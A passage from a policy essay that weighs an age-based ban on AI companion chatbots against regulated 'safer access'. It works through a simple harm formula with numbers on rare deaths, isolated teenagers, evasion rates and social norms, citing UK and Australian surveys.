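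**Rights.** The formula measures an hour of comfort and a loss of liberty on the same scale. Someone who accepts the tests for justified restriction could reject a ban that applies to competent adults even if it scored slightly higher than the alternatives.

The comparison also leaves out people who never wanted a companion. Every adult may have to prove their age, and *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that governments may try to close loopholes by restricting VPNs, the anonymous browsing network Tor or open-source operating systems. Those restrictions would affect people who use these tools for work or privacy.

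**Rare catastrophic harm.** Including deaths in an average requires knowing how often companions cause them and deciding how much each should count. Suppose one death counts as 50,000 units. If safer access causes one death per 100,000 users, *S* rises by only 0.5. If it causes one per 10,000, *S* rises by 5, from 4 to 9 in the original example, and *nS* becomes 10.8. Restriction would then do less harm however many people moved to unregulated products, unless those products also caused more deaths than the figure of 10 allows for. The available evidence can't distinguish between these rates, and companions may also prevent some suicides.

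In *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, Gill argues that the benefits and risks are concentrated in the same isolated young people. In a UK survey Gill cites, about a quarter of vulnerable children said they used chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to, compared with 9% of all children. A law based on age treats isolated children the same as classmates with plenty of friends.

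Suppose 80 of 100 teenagers have friends and 20 are isolated, with the original values of 10 for *U*, 4 for *S* and 1.2 for *n*. Among those with friends, 20% evade the ban and *L* is 1, so the ban produces 224 units of harm, compared with 384 for safer access. Among the isolated, 60% evade it and *L* is 3, so the ban produces 144 units, compared with 96. The ban produces less harm overall, 368 units compared with 480, but isolated teenagers do worse under it. A government could reduce the harm to them by funding counselors and youth groups before the ban starts.

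The calculation treats *s* as fixed, but people's willingness to obey a ban depends partly on what others do, so if few people obey at first, even fewer may obey later. In the Australian surveys reported by the Max Planck Society, 45% of teenagers thought those who left social media were less popular, and only 4% thought they were more popular. Half reported leaving at least one platform and then returning when they saw that most others had stayed.

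Norms can also move the other way. The share of Australian children who agreed that most kids their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0% in eSafety's survey, even though most were still using it. If younger children come to see an AI partner as unusual, fewer may want one. But safer access could make companions seem more normal, since one that schools and parents approve of may become an ordinary part of growing up. That would raise *n* over many years, long after a typical trial had ended.
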